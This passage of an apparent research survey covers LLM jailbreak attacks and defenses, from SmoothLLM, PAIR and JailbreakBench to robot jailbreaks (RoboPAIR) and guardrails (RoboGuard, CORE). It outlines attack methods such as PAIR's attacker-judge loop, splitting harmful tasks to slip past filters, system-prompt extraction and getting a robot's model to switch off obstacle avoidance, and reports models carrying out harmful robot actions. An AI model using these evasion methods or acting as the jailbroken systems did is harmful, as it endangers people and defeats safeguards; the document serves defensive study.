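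Their theorem, described earlier, applies to any defense that votes on independently altered copies, and it depends only on α, not on k. They describe the bound as tight, but it requires a higher α than necessary. For ten copies and a 95 percent chance of refusal, the bound requires an α of 0.89, while the exact binomial formula requires only about 0.70.

To connect α to the amount of damage, Lin and colleagues assume that it starts at zero and grows at least in proportion to q, so that α ≥ Lq. The bound then becomes

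$$q\;\ge\;\frac{1}{2L}\left(1+\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\ln\frac1\varepsilon}\right)$$

where ε is the acceptable chance of failure. Suppose that each extra percentage point of damage adds at least six points to the chance of refusal, so L is 6. With ten copies and ε = 0.05, the defense must alter about 15 percent of the prompt. They call L a Lipschitz constant, but a Lipschitz constant limits how fast something can change, while this argument needs a minimum rate of change.

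Replacing k with L is more realistic because α can rise gradually instead of jumping at a fixed number of changes. But a defender can estimate L only for known attacks, by altering many copies of each and counting refusals. A new fluent attack may have an L close to zero.

### Attacks that target the defense

Most of the results so far come from attacks made against an undefended model and then replayed against a defended one, not from adaptive attacks. Robey and colleagues pointed out that GCG can't attack SmoothLLM directly, because random character changes and a majority vote provide no usable gradients. They instead ran GCG against a substitute that alters tokens rather than characters. The resulting suffixes were no stronger against SmoothLLM than ordinary ones. This is weak evidence of security, because the substitute may have been a poor approximation of SmoothLLM.

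PAIR needs no gradients, so it can revise its prompts using the defended chatbot's own responses. The table shows the results of such adaptive attacks on Vicuna and the share of instructions that the defended model followed. Ji's team used a larger version of Vicuna than Lin's team did, so their columns aren't directly comparable. The undefended figures are for ordinary PAIR.

| Defense | PAIR success, Ji and colleagues | PAIR success, Lin and colleagues | Instructions followed, Ji and colleagues | Instructions followed, Lin and colleagues |
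|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 98% | 46.8% | 38.1% |
| Perplexity filter | Not tested | 98% | Not tested | 37.7% |
| Paraphrasing | 70% | Not tested | 29.8% | Not tested |
| SmoothLLM | 48% | 60% | 18.7% | 19.8% |
| SemanticSmooth, trained choice | 34% | 28% | 44.2% | 35.4% |
| Damage and repair, trained choice | Not tested | 22% | Not tested | 36.7% |
| Erase-and-check | 28% | 12% | 22.9% | 19.3% |

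Paraphrasing seemed to help against replayed attacks but barely slowed PAIR once the attack could adapt. In tests by Ji's team, SmoothLLM let about half the attacks through and followed fewer than half as many instructions as the undefended model. The two rewriting methods are better on both measures. Erase-and-check allowed the fewest PAIR jailbreaks, even though its proof doesn't cover them. However, it also refused many harmless prompts.

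AutoDAN, which gradually refines hand-written jailbreaks, was harder to stop. It succeeded 90 percent of the time against undefended Vicuna. When Ji's team adapted it to each defense, it succeeded 42 percent of the time against SemanticSmooth, 56 percent against SmoothLLM with swaps and 60 percent against erase-and-check. The tests used only 50 harmful requests, so a four-point difference represents two requests.

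### Guard models and combined defenses

A service can also use a separate *guard model* to check prompts and responses. Hase and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3, a public model from Meta, on saved attacks against Vicuna and the responses they produced. It flagged 79 of 80 successful GCG jailbreaks and all 89 successful RandomSearch jailbreaks, but only 55 of 69 from PAIR. It also flagged at least half of the failed attacks in each group. The study counts these as false positives, but blocking a failed attack doesn't harm ordinary users, so the figures don't show how often the guard would interrupt harmless conversations.

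Guard models are vulnerable too. Hase and colleagues cite a 2024 attack that worked on both closed chatbots and the moderation system OpenAI used to guard its models. They expect practical systems to combine several defenses, with a guard model checking a chatbot that has its own protection.

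## JailbreakBench and the effort to standardize jailbreak testing

In the Penn team's SmoothLLM tests, GCG's success rate against an undefended Vicuna was 98 percent on one set of harmful requests and 58 percent on another. The first test counted any response without a stock refusal phrase as a jailbreak. Such differences in testing were common in 2023, so researchers could not tell from published numbers which attack was strongest or which defense worked best. In 2024, researchers from Penn, ETH Zurich, EPFL and Sony AI released JailbreakBench, a public benchmark meant to make results comparable.

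As Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) explained in *JailbreakBench*, researchers had no agreed definition of a successful jailbreak and calculated costs in different ways. Many withheld their prompts or code, and others tested commercial models that their developers kept changing. Some collections of harmful requests contained duplicates or tasks that a text model can't do.

Even the choice of requests can affect success rates a lot. In the team's results, PAIR succeeded against Vicuna on 83 percent of the requests from AdvBench, the older collection, but on only 58 percent of the newly written ones. The team considered success rates relatively consistent across sources and attributed the differences to the mix of topics. Only 18 requests came from AdvBench, so chance may also have contributed.

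### PAIR

Before PAIR, testers either wrote jailbreaks by hand, which takes time and creativity, or used automated white-box methods such as GCG. Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, automated the first approach by having one language model test another:

1. An attacker model writes a version of the harmful request.
2. The target model responds.
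3. A judge decides whether the response is a jailbreak.
4. If it isn't, the attacker model receives the response and the verdict, and writes a new version.

PAIR's attacker model keeps the history of its attempts, while the target gets each attempt as a new conversation. The standard setup runs 30 exchanges in parallel for up to three rounds each, so PAIR uses at most 90 queries per request. The table gives the results for 100 requests.

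| Target | Success rate | Average queries per success |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 88% | 10.0 |
| Gemini Pro | 73% | 23.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 51% | 33.0 |
| GPT-4 | 48% | 23.7 |
| Llama-2 | 4% | 56.0 |
| Claude 1 | 3% | 13.7 |
| Claude 2 | 0% | – |

The twenty queries in the title are therefore a slight underestimate for most targets, but GCG used about 256,000 queries per request. Both the original paper and Robey's thesis report a reduction of more than 250-fold. On Vicuna, the reduction was more than 25,000-fold.

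These averages cover only successful attacks. JailbreakBench later reported that PAIR averaged 34 queries on Vicuna and 88 on Llama-2. PAIR never succeeded against Llama-2 in that test, so the newer averages must include failures. The increase from 10 to 34 on Vicuna therefore doesn't mean the model became harder to attack.

Most successes came in the first or second round, with diminishing returns after that. Much of PAIR's strength may therefore come from making many separate attempts rather than from repeatedly revising one. The choice of attacker model also matters. Against Vicuna, the open model Mixtral succeeded 88 percent of the time, while GPT-3.5 succeeded only 69 percent of the time, possibly because its safety training made it less likely to write attack prompts.

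A developer can use the same loop to look for weaknesses in a model before releasing it. Robey calls PAIR a general template for *red teaming*, the practice of attacking a system to find its flaws. A successful PAIR attack on Vicuna took 34 seconds and cost about three cents.

### Six judges and one set of responses

PAIR uses its judge both to decide when to stop and to measure success, so a lenient judge can inflate its results. If a judge wrongly accepted 2 percent of failed responses, independently each time, then over 90 failed attempts it would have an 84 percent chance of accepting at least one. The actual inflation must have been much smaller, because PAIR's success rates on Llama-2 and both Claude models were close to zero.

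In the PAIR paper, Chao and colleagues used Llama Guard, Meta's guard model, to judge whether attacks succeeded. In a test on 100 responses, it wrongly counted only 7 percent of failed attacks as jailbreaks but missed 47 percent of the actual jailbreaks. They preferred a judge that undercounts jailbreaks to one that counts harmless responses as successes.

For JailbreakBench, the researchers tested judges on 300 responses, 200 to attacks and 100 to harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Three experts labeled the responses to the attacks, agreeing about 95 percent of the time, and their majority vote was the standard. The published error rates imply that 110 of the 300 were true jailbreaks. The last column, calculated from the same rates, shows how many jailbreaks each judge would have counted.

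| Judge | Agreement with experts | False positive rate | Jailbreaks missed | Jailbreaks counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal-phrase rule | 56.0% | 64.2% | 9.1% | 222 |
| HarmBench classifier | 78.3% | 26.8% | 12.7% | 147 |
| Llama-3-70B | 90.7% | 11.6% | 5.5% | 126 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 87.7% | 13.2% | 10.9% | 123 |
| GPT-4 | 90.3% | 10.0% | 9.1% | 119 |
| Llama Guard | 72.0% | 9.0% | 60.9% | 60 |

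The same responses would therefore have a success rate of 74 percent under the refusal-phrase rule, 20 percent under Llama Guard and 37 percent under the experts' labels.

A judge's error rate also depends on the test. The refusal-phrase rule had a false positive rate of only 23 percent in the PAIR team's comparison. The harmless prompts probably explain most of the increase, because the rule counts any ordinary answer as a jailbreak. If it flagged all 100 answers to harmless prompts, it wrongly flagged only 22 of the 90 failed jailbreaks, or 24 percent.

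Chao and colleagues chose Llama-3-70B as the judge that decides whether a jailbreak succeeded in JailbreakBench. GPT-4 was about as accurate, but OpenAI could change it at any time, while anyone can keep using the same copy of an open model.

The change of judge may have reversed the ranking of two attacks. Both Penn-led teams tested PAIR and GCG against Vicuna on the same 100 requests. With Llama Guard as the judge, PAIR had a success rate of 88 percent and GCG 56 percent. With Llama-3-70B, GCG's rate was 80 percent and PAIR's was 69 percent. GCG's higher score is unsurprising, since Llama Guard misses many jailbreaks. PAIR's lower score is harder to interpret because its judge also steers the attack, so the two teams may have scored different responses.

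### What JailbreakBench standardizes

The benchmark's dataset has 100 harmful requests, ten in each of ten categories such as fraud, privacy and malware. The categories are based on OpenAI's usage policies. The team wrote 55 of the requests and took the rest from earlier collections. Each harmful request is paired with a harmless one on the same topic. For example, a request to plan a fake charity is paired with one to describe businesses that have misused donations. A model that refuses both may be reacting to the topic rather than to the harm.

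Researchers who submit an attack must supply its *artifacts*, which are the exact prompts, the responses and the judge's verdicts. They also state whether the threat model is white-box, black-box or transfer, where transfer means they made the prompts for a different model. The benchmark accepts any kind of attack on the prompt but doesn't let attackers write the beginning of a model's response or change its *system prompt*, the developer's standing instructions.

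The software fixes each model's system prompt, limits responses to 150 tokens and always selects the most likely next token, which removes nearly all randomness. But the system prompts differ between models. Llama-2's contains long instructions to avoid harmful content, while Vicuna's only calls for helpful, detailed and polite answers. Some of Llama-2's resistance to jailbreaks may therefore come from its system prompt rather than its training.

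A public leaderboard, built with RobustBench's code, lists results for attacks and defenses. Entrants may not use the official judge while developing their methods, and the organizers may check suspicious entries by hand. They also flag any model or defense that refuses more than 90 percent of the 100 harmless requests, which is a very lenient limit.

### The first results

The table gives the success rates of the first four attacks.

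| Attack | Vicuna | Llama-2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 69% | 0% | 71% | 34% |
| GCG | 80% | 3% | 47% | 4% |
| A popular hand-written template | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| RandomSearch | 89% | 90% | 93% | 78% |

Llama-2 looked almost immune to jailbreaks until RandomSearch succeeded against it 90 percent of the time. A low success rate may mean only that nobody has tried the right attack. RandomSearch needed an average of 2 queries on Vicuna and 25 on Llama-2, but these figures exclude the work of preparing its template and starting suffix, so the effort required by different attacks was still not fully comparable.

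The team then replayed the saved prompts against defended models. RandomSearch had success rates of 61 to 88 percent against a perplexity filter, 8 to 25 percent against erase-and-check, and 5 percent or less against a defense that randomly replaced 5 percent of the words with synonyms. Across all four attacks, the highest success rate against synonym replacement was 24 percent.

Chao and colleagues acknowledge that replayed attacks are an easy test. In their results, PAIR never got past erase-and-check on Vicuna, although it sometimes did in the adaptive tests described in the previous section. The synonym defense might also do much worse against an attacker who knew about it.

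Without any defense, Vicuna refused 9 percent of the harmless requests. Llama-2, which resisted most attacks, refused more than 60 percent, making it much less useful to ordinary users. Adding the defenses didn't raise refusal rates substantially. However, this check only counts refusals, so it can't detect a drop in answer quality, which was SmoothLLM's main problem. The team describes it as a quick sanity check and recommends fuller tests of usefulness.

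### Objections and the team's replies

The team kept the benchmark to 100 requests to make testing faster. If an attack succeeds on half of them, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way, so many differences on the leaderboard could be due to chance.

The requests are also public. Maple, Yucel and colleagues point out in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) that developers can train models on open prompts and tune them against open judges, which raises scores without making the models more robust. The JailbreakBench team's ban on using its judge addresses only part of this problem. The team also encourages developers to train on the stored jailbreaks, because this could make models safer, but a model trained on them may do well on those prompts and still be vulnerable to new ones. The team warns against judging a model or defense by the stored attacks alone.

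A third objection is that a chatbot can comply with a harmful request while giving little useful information. Maple and colleagues cite StrongREJECT, a 2024 benchmark whose creators argued that yes-or-no scoring can overstate an attack's success in such cases. JailbreakBench's judge partly avoids this problem because its instructions require specific harmful details and exclude responses that merely agree to help. But it doesn't check whether the details are correct, and a 150-token limit cuts off long answers.

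Publishing working jailbreaks may also help people misuse chatbots. Chao and colleagues reply that the code for most attacks was already public, that search engines can provide most of the information requested, and that the prompts help developers train safer models. They shared the prompts and results with leading AI companies before publication. They report that GCG's success rate against OpenAI's models later fell to about 5 percent, probably because of safety patches, although their main table lists 47 percent for GPT-3.5.

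The reply about search engines is reasonable, but it supports another criticism, that a successful jailbreak gives an attacker little if anyone can find the answers online. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, make this argument against existing jailbreak benchmarks in general. They found that weak models could already complete most of the chemical, biological and cybercrime tasks in HarmBench, a similar benchmark, after a simple jailbreak. Robey, Pappas, Wong and Hassani worked on both that paper and JailbreakBench.

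Within two months of JailbreakBench's release, several research teams had used its dataset, prompts or judge. The organizers count Google's Gemini 1.5 report among these early uses. In 2025, Hase and colleagues still relied on its RandomSearch results in their study of defenses. In June 2024, the organizers described the dataset as actively maintained but planned only minor corrections. The four models in the benchmark's standard tests date from 2023 and January 2024, so the original results are of little use for judging current chatbots.

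### Misuse spread over many queries

Brown and colleagues, most of them at Penn, studied attackers who never ask an openly harmful question. The attacker breaks a harmful task into parts that look innocent, asks a strong, safety-trained model about each, and has a weaker model without safeguards combine the answers. A chatbot or filter that examines one conversation at a time may find nothing to refuse.

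To measure this, the team defined *misuse uplift* as the strong model's contribution to the attacker's success:

$$\Delta(T)=r_{\text{attack}}(T)-r_{\text{weak}}(T)$$

Here T is a set of harmful tasks, and each r is the share of them completed correctly, one with the attack and one with the weak model alone. If the weak model completes 20 percent and the attack 50 percent, the uplift is 30 percentage points. Uplift is small on easy tasks because the weak model can complete them alone.

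The team therefore needed questions that weak models get wrong, safety-trained models refuse, and strong models without such safeguards can answer. About 1 percent of 4,800 computer-written candidates met all three conditions, leaving 50 multiple-choice biology questions. The researchers also made a cybersecurity set. The table shows the share of biology questions answered correctly, with refusals counted as wrong.

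| Strong model | Asked directly | PAIR | Task split into parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 35.3% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 62.7% | 65.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.0% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 13.3% | 50.6% |

Splitting the task outperformed PAIR by the widest margin on GPT-5, which refused nearly every direct question. It did not outperform PAIR on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which answered most direct questions. The test had only 50 questions, so small differences mean little. The answers counted as correct were those on which three strong models agreed, so some may be wrong.

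Llama Guard 3 had more trouble detecting the individual parts of a split task than ordinary jailbreaks, with an AUROC of 0.60 compared with 0.71. Training it on examples raised these figures to 0.76 and 0.89. The team also tried a *stateful defense*, which keeps up to 30 of each user's most suspicious queries and has a model judge them together. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, this raised the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.86. But attackers who hid harmful queries among many harmless ones could still cause a high rate of false alarms, and the defense works only if the provider can link all of a user's queries to one account.

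JailbreakBench could publish its requests partly because the answers were easy to find. Brown and colleagues' questions are useful for testing only because their answers are hard to find, and the team offers the questions only under controlled access.

### The MLCommons benchmark and its resilience gap

MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, released version 1.0 of its jailbreak benchmark in 2026. Maple and colleagues tested eight models with 264 harmful requests in 11 categories, first in plain form and then rewritten with known jailbreak techniques. The *resilience gap* is the drop in the share of safe responses:

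$$RG=\text{NVR}_{\text{baseline}}-\text{NVR}_{\text{attack}}$$

where NVR is the non-violating response rate. On average, 11.08 percent of responses were unsafe without an attack and 18.65 percent with one, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. This separates the effect of the attack from the model's ordinary behavior. Unsafe responses about violent crime rose from 1.56 to 16.67 percent, while those involving sexual content fell from 20.31 to 17.67 percent. The two rates under attack are almost the same, but only the first category had strong safeguards for the attacks to weaken.

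A small gap doesn't necessarily mean that a model is robust. Three large models, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without one. They may have recognized the jailbreaks, failed to understand the rewritten requests, or given disguised answers that the automated judge couldn't read. The three smallest models had an average gap of about 21 points. One of them, Qwen 2.5 7B, helped generate one of the attacks and select the attack settings, which may have exaggerated its gap.

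The automated judge scores whether a response treats the harmful behavior as acceptable separately from whether it gives practical help. Either can make a response unsafe, so an endorsement without useful information still counts as unsafe. On a calibration set of 859 responses, the judge missed 16.4 percent of unsafe responses and flagged 37.9 percent of safe ones. These rates can't hold on the benchmark itself, because the judge would then report at least 37.9 percent of any model's responses as unsafe, and the average under attack was less than half that. The judge's error rate on the benchmark is therefore unknown. The human standard is also weaker than JailbreakBench's, because a single reviewer labeled all but 40 of the calibration responses.

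MLCommons lets only authorized auditors and researchers examine its attack prompts. This makes it harder for developers to train on the test and for attackers to reuse the prompts, but most outsiders can't check the results as they can with JailbreakBench. Maple and colleagues also criticize JailbreakBench for giving little reason for its choice of four models. They chose their own models mainly by number of downloads, but included no closed commercial systems.

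Results can't be compared even between versions of the MLCommons benchmark. Version 0.5 reported an average gap of 19.8 points for text models, more than twice the new figure. Maple and colleagues caution that the smaller gap isn't direct evidence of safer models, because the models, requests, attacks and judge had all changed.

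## Jailbreak tests on robots controlled by language models

The benchmarks in the previous section test text output, but a language model that controls a robot can also move a vehicle or an arm. In October 2024, five Penn researchers, including Alexander Robey, Hamed Hassani and George Pappas, released RoboPAIR, a version of the PAIR jailbreak attack for robots. It succeeded in every trial on three systems. In 2025, the same five researchers released RoboGuard, which checks a robot's plans against its surroundings and corrects unsafe plans.

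### From an instruction to a movement

The language model breaks a user's plain-language instruction into steps, and software turns the steps into calls to the robot's *application programming interface* (API), the set of commands the robot can carry out. After each action, sensors record the result and the model can revise its plan, as Huang, Karthick V B and colleagues explain in *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026), a survey of attacks and defenses.

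Suppose someone asks a wheeled robot whether a loading dock is clear. The model plans three steps, which become three calls: drive to the dock, take a picture, and describe the picture. If a closed door blocks the way, the robot reports it and the model looks for another route. Ordinary navigation software chooses the path and speed, so the model doesn't control the motors.

The robot carries out the model's calls regardless of the text around them, so a verbal refusal doesn't necessarily stop it. Huang and colleagues describe BadRobot, a 2024 project by other researchers, which found that a model may refuse a command verbally and still produce a plan that the robot can execute. A model may also agree to a harmful request but call a command that doesn't exist, in which case the robot does nothing.

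Models may also refuse less often when they control robots, because robot software usually needs commands in a fixed structure. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) cites earlier evidence that models refuse less reliably when they must produce structured output. The paper tested 72 models on 270 harmful instructions for a simulated medical robot, and it warns that free-text tests may underestimate the risk once a model controls a machine.

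Even a correct refusal policy for chatbots would miss some dangers in robots, because the same movement can be safe or harmful depending on the robot's surroundings. Driving forward one meter is harmless in an empty room but not if someone is standing in front of the robot.

### Three systems and seven tasks each

Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots*, chose systems that gave an attacker different amounts of access.

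| System | Language model | Attacker's access | What counted as a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's Dolphins, a self-driving model | Dolphins | White-box: everything, including the weights | A dangerous driving plan |
| Clearpath Robotics' Jackal, a wheeled robot | GPT-4o | Gray-box: the model, its system prompt and the system's design, but no control over the low-level software | The robot carried out the actions |
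| Unitree's Go2, a robot dog | Probably GPT-3.5 | Black-box: voice commands only | The robot physically performed the action |

The team knew more about the Go2 than "black-box" suggests, because it had gotten the robot to reveal its system prompt. The team used that prompt to develop the attacks against OpenAI's models, then gave the attacks to the robot as voice commands.

The team tested each system on seven harmful tasks. For Dolphins, each task came with a short driving video, and the goals included hitting pedestrians and running a red light. The two robots had the same seven tasks, which included blocking an emergency exit, entering a forbidden area, spying on people and colliding with someone. The team tried every method five times on each task, for a total of 35 trials per method on each system. Two experts checked the jailbreaks.

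Ordinary PAIR works poorly on robots. Its prompts tend to be requests for information, such as a story or a tutorial, rather than for actions. When they produce code, it often calls commands the robot doesn't have. RoboPAIR therefore gives the attacking model information about the robot's API and tells the judge to consider whether the response contains code. It also adds a *syntax checker*, another language model that scores whether the robot could execute the response. The search ends when both the judge and the syntax checker give their top score, or after ten rounds.

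The table gives the number of successes in 35 trials.

| Method | Dolphins | Jackal | Go2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| PAIR | 9 | 5 | 17 |
| Hand-written template | 33 | 30 | 31 |
| Repeating a refused request with less detail | 35 | 32 | 34 |
| RoboPAIR | 35 | 35 | 35 |

The changes to PAIR raised the total from 31 to 105 successes out of 105. But repeating a refused request with less detail succeeded 101 times, so an attacker hardly needed an automated search. Robey and colleagues also make this point and conclude that such robots are "fundamentally unaligned, even for non-adversarial inputs".

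That conclusion is a little too strong for the repeated requests. Without the incriminating details, a repeated request may be an innocent instruction to move a short distance and stop. The models should still have refused, because the original request was in their conversation history, but a filter that reads only the instruction could not detect the danger.

A safety system offers little protection against a jailbreak if the jailbroken model can turn it off. The Go2's API included a command to switch off obstacle avoidance, and the researchers made one attack worse by getting the model to use it. The Jackal's planner, by contrast, could not bypass the robot's low-level software.

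The 100 percent rates come from small samples. Even 35 successes in 35 independent trials would be compatible with a true rate of about 90 percent, and these trials probably weren't independent, because each task was attempted five times. The harms were also staged, since no robot carried a real bomb and Dolphins only wrote plans about video clips. The team judged that these systems did not yet pose a catastrophic risk, partly because they couldn't carry out harmful actions without targeted prompting and partly because attacking the two robots required physical access.

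### What the manufacturers did

Robey and colleagues shared a draft with Nvidia, Clearpath, Unitree and leading AI companies before publishing. They thank the three manufacturers in their paper for "thoughtful dialogue". Wojcik (2024) wrote in Penn's announcement, *Penn Engineering Research Discovers Critical Vulnerabilities in AI-Enabled Robots*, that the university was working with the companies on testing their safety measures. Choi reported in the IEEE Spectrum article *It's Surprisingly Easy to Jailbreak LLM-Driven Robots* that none of the manufacturers replied to requests for comment. Neither Penn's announcement nor Choi's article mentions a specific change to a product.

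### How RoboGuard corrects a plan

The RoboPAIR paper ended with a call for filters that place hard limits on a robot's actions and take its surroundings into account. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, built one. Before the robot starts work, an operator gives RoboGuard general safety rules and a description of the robot. RoboGuard then works in two stages:

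1. A separate language model, the *root of trust*, receives the rules and the robot's current map of rooms and objects. It reasons about how each rule applies there and writes formal constraints.
2. Planning software compares the robot's proposed plan with the constraints. If they conflict, it produces a plan that obeys the constraints and departs as little as possible from what the user wanted.

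RoboGuard doesn't show the root-of-trust model the user's prompts, so a jailbreak that works on the robot's planner doesn't reach that model. RoboGuard expresses its constraints in *temporal logic*, a formal language for stating what must happen always, eventually or in a certain order.

Suppose one rule is "never block an emergency exit", and the map shows a storeroom, a hallway and an emergency exit at the end of the hallway. The root-of-trust model could write

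$$\square\,\neg\,\text{park}(\text{exit})$$

where □ means "at every step" and ¬ means "not". A jailbroken planner then proposes to drive to the storeroom, drive down the hallway and park at the exit. The last step violates the constraint. The software keeps the first two steps and has the robot stop in the hallway, well short of the door. If the hallway ended at an ordinary closet, the same rule would produce no constraint there, and the robot could park at the closet as asked.

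*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* reports in its abstract that, in simulated and real-robot tests with strong jailbreaks, robots executed more than 92 percent of unsafe plans without RoboGuard and fewer than 3 percent with it. Ravichandran and colleagues also tested adaptive attacks, and the detailed results give rates of 2.5 to 5.2 percent for these, so the abstract's figure doesn't cover all of them. The team reports that RoboGuard didn't reduce performance on safe plans, an advantage over SmoothLLM, whose altered prompts make a chatbot's ordinary answers worse. The paper appeared in *IEEE Robotics and Automation Letters* in 2026, according to its project page.

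If attempts were independent, a 5.2 percent success rate would give an attacker who made 20 of them about a 66 percent chance of succeeding at least once. An operator would still need to notice repeated attacks and cut off the user.

### What happens when the map is wrong

RoboGuard's second stage can enforce only the constraints that the first stage writes, and those depend on the map. If the robot mislabels the emergency exit as a closet door, the first stage won't write the constraint in the example, and the unsafe plan will pass. Ravichandran and colleagues list the need for an accurate model of the surroundings as one of RoboGuard's limits. An attacker might exploit this by altering the scene instead of the prompt, perhaps with something like Maryland's sweatshirts that hide people from object detectors.

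The Penn group's next system, CORE, doesn't need a map in advance. Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*, use a model that interprets camera images to decide which areas are safe. If it recognizes a wet-floor sign, for example, it can mark the area around the sign as unsafe. Other software finds the sign in the image and transfers the marked area to a grid of the floor. As the robot moves, it collects many observations of each grid cell and estimates

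$$\Pr[\text{cell is safe}]=\frac{n_{\text{safe}}}{n_{\text{safe}}+n_{\text{unsafe}}}$$

where each n is a count of observations. A cell with 45 safe and 5 unsafe observations gets 90 percent. The robot may enter only cells above a chosen threshold.

To keep the robot inside the safe area, CORE limits how fast it can approach the edge. If h is the distance to the edge, the rule is

$$\frac{dh}{dt}\ge-\alpha(h)$$

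where α is a function that rises with h and is zero at the edge. Suppose α(h) is half of h per second. Two meters from the edge, the robot may approach at up to 1 meter per second, and at 20 centimeters it may approach at only 10 centimeters per second. At each moment, the software chooses the permitted command closest to the one the robot's own controller wanted.

CORE prevented nearly five times as many unsafe plans as methods that don't reason about context, and performed almost as well as a system given the correct context. Its guarantee accounts for perception errors, but the guarantee is a probability averaged over many environments, and part of the risk it allows is reserved for scenes the model can't interpret. It also assumes that the robot detects a dangerous area before entering it. CORE controls only where a robot goes, so it wouldn't stop a robot arm from doing something dangerous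 with an object in front of it.

### Robot arms and the models of 2026

Newer models are much better at controlling robots than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Three of the four had nearly perfect scores for following instructions, though all four did less well at handling objects. The argument that robots are too limited to be dangerous without detailed prompting is therefore weaker than it was in 2024.

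In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) tested whether newer models refuse dangerous instructions when they control a two-armed robot. Their benchmark, RoboHarm, has five tasks: stabbing a baby doll, heating a can of compressed air, putting a screwdriver into a toaster, putting a lithium battery pack into water, and mixing ammonia with bleach. The requests involved little or no attempt to trick the model. The table gives average refusal rates for seven models. All rows except the two text rows come from tests on a simulated robot.

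| What the model did | Refused |
|---|---|
| Answered a user who asked for instructions | 73% |
| Described its plan after learning that it controlled a robot | 84% |
| Wrote code for the robot, without images | 25% |
| Moved the grippers, using camera images | 19% |
| Moved the grippers, using images and a list of the objects | 18% |
| Set the angles of the arm's joints, using images | 19% |

The results for gripper control were similar on a physical robot, where the models refused in 18 percent of 612 trials. With joint control, they refused in 41 percent of 252 trials. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refused every request in text but none on the physical robot.

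Failure to recognize the objects can't fully explain the drop in refusals. When models received the same list of objects in both settings, they refused the can, screwdriver and battery tasks in 172 of 210 text samples, but never while moving the simulated grippers. On the physical robot, Claude Fable 5.1 read both labels in 21 of 22 gripper trials with bleach and ammonia, and went ahead with the task in 18 of those 21. In the 174 runs where a model agreed to heat the can, it never mentioned pressure, explosion or flammability.

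The most common failure on the physical robot was misidentifying the object. GPT-6 Sol never recognized the doll as a doll. This is a problem for any defense that relies on a list of objects, including RoboGuard, because a rule against harming people or anything resembling them doesn't apply if the robot identifies the doll as a bag. Better perception wouldn't necessarily produce more refusals, however. In 35 of the 69 cases where a model refused the doll task before moving, it refused because the doll might be a real infant, so a model that could tell it was a doll might comply more often.

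RoboHarm has only five tasks, with one wording each, and stabbing a doll is not harmful in itself. An AI judge labeled the simulated trials. Sun and colleagues add that models may have detected that they were being tested and so refused more often than they would in ordinary use. The study doesn't repeat RoboPAIR's attacks, so it can't show whether they would still work. But it supports Robey and colleagues' suspicion that a robot may carry out harmful instructions without an elaborate jailbreak.

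### Detectors, standards and models without plans

One alternative to correcting plans is to detect the attack. *Preventing Robotic Jailbreaking via Multimodal Domain Adaptation* (2025) presents J-DAPT, a detector that learns to recognize robot jailbreaks from chatbot jailbreaks because robot examples are scarce. The paper argues that large detection models can be accurate but too slow for a robot, while small ones are fast but unreliable. A detector also can't help when a robot carries out a harmless instruction dangerously. *Embodied Red Teaming for Auditing Robotic Foundation Models* (2024) found such cases, including a robot that behaved unexpectedly when told to rotate an object in place.

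*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, a position paper for the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, argues for separate safeguards. It distinguishes whether an action is physically safe for the robot to perform, whether it makes sense in context, and whether it fits what people intend and expect. Placing a pressurized can on a burner could pass a check on the arm's speed and force and still be dangerous. Designers are also trying to fit language models into established safety rules. In *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose a design they describe as compliant with International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standards.

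RoboGuard's method needs a plan with named steps, but *vision-language-action models* turn images and instructions directly into movements. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes research in which text jailbreaks could make commonly used models of this kind produce any movement in their range, often with lasting effects. A guard for such a robot would have to check the movements themselves, as CORE does for driving.

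## The TRAILS institute and the ASSET center

Many of the researchers in the previous sections belong to one of two institutions that promote trustworthy AI. The National Science Foundation (NSF) has funded the Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law & Society (TRAILS) at Maryland since 2023. Penn's engineering school founded the ASSET center in 2022. Both cover much more than attacks and defenses, so a researcher's membership doesn't show that the institution paid for a particular paper.

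### The federal award behind TRAILS

NSF announced TRAILS in May 2023 as the first institute of its kind to integrate participatory design, technology and AI governance. It was one of seven new AI institutes that shared $140 million. The University of Maryland's *UMD Leads New $20M NSF Institute for Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists George Washington University (GW) and Morgan State University as partners, with support from Cornell University and private organizations such as Arthur AI, FinRegLab and Techstars. Part of TRAILS's $20 million in funding comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards.

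The federal grant for TRAILS arrives in installments. HigherGov's copy of the grant record, *Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law and Society (TRAILS)*, lists an initial commitment of $2.25 million and a total of $17.19 million by September 2025. The award runs from June 1, 2023, to May 31, 2028.

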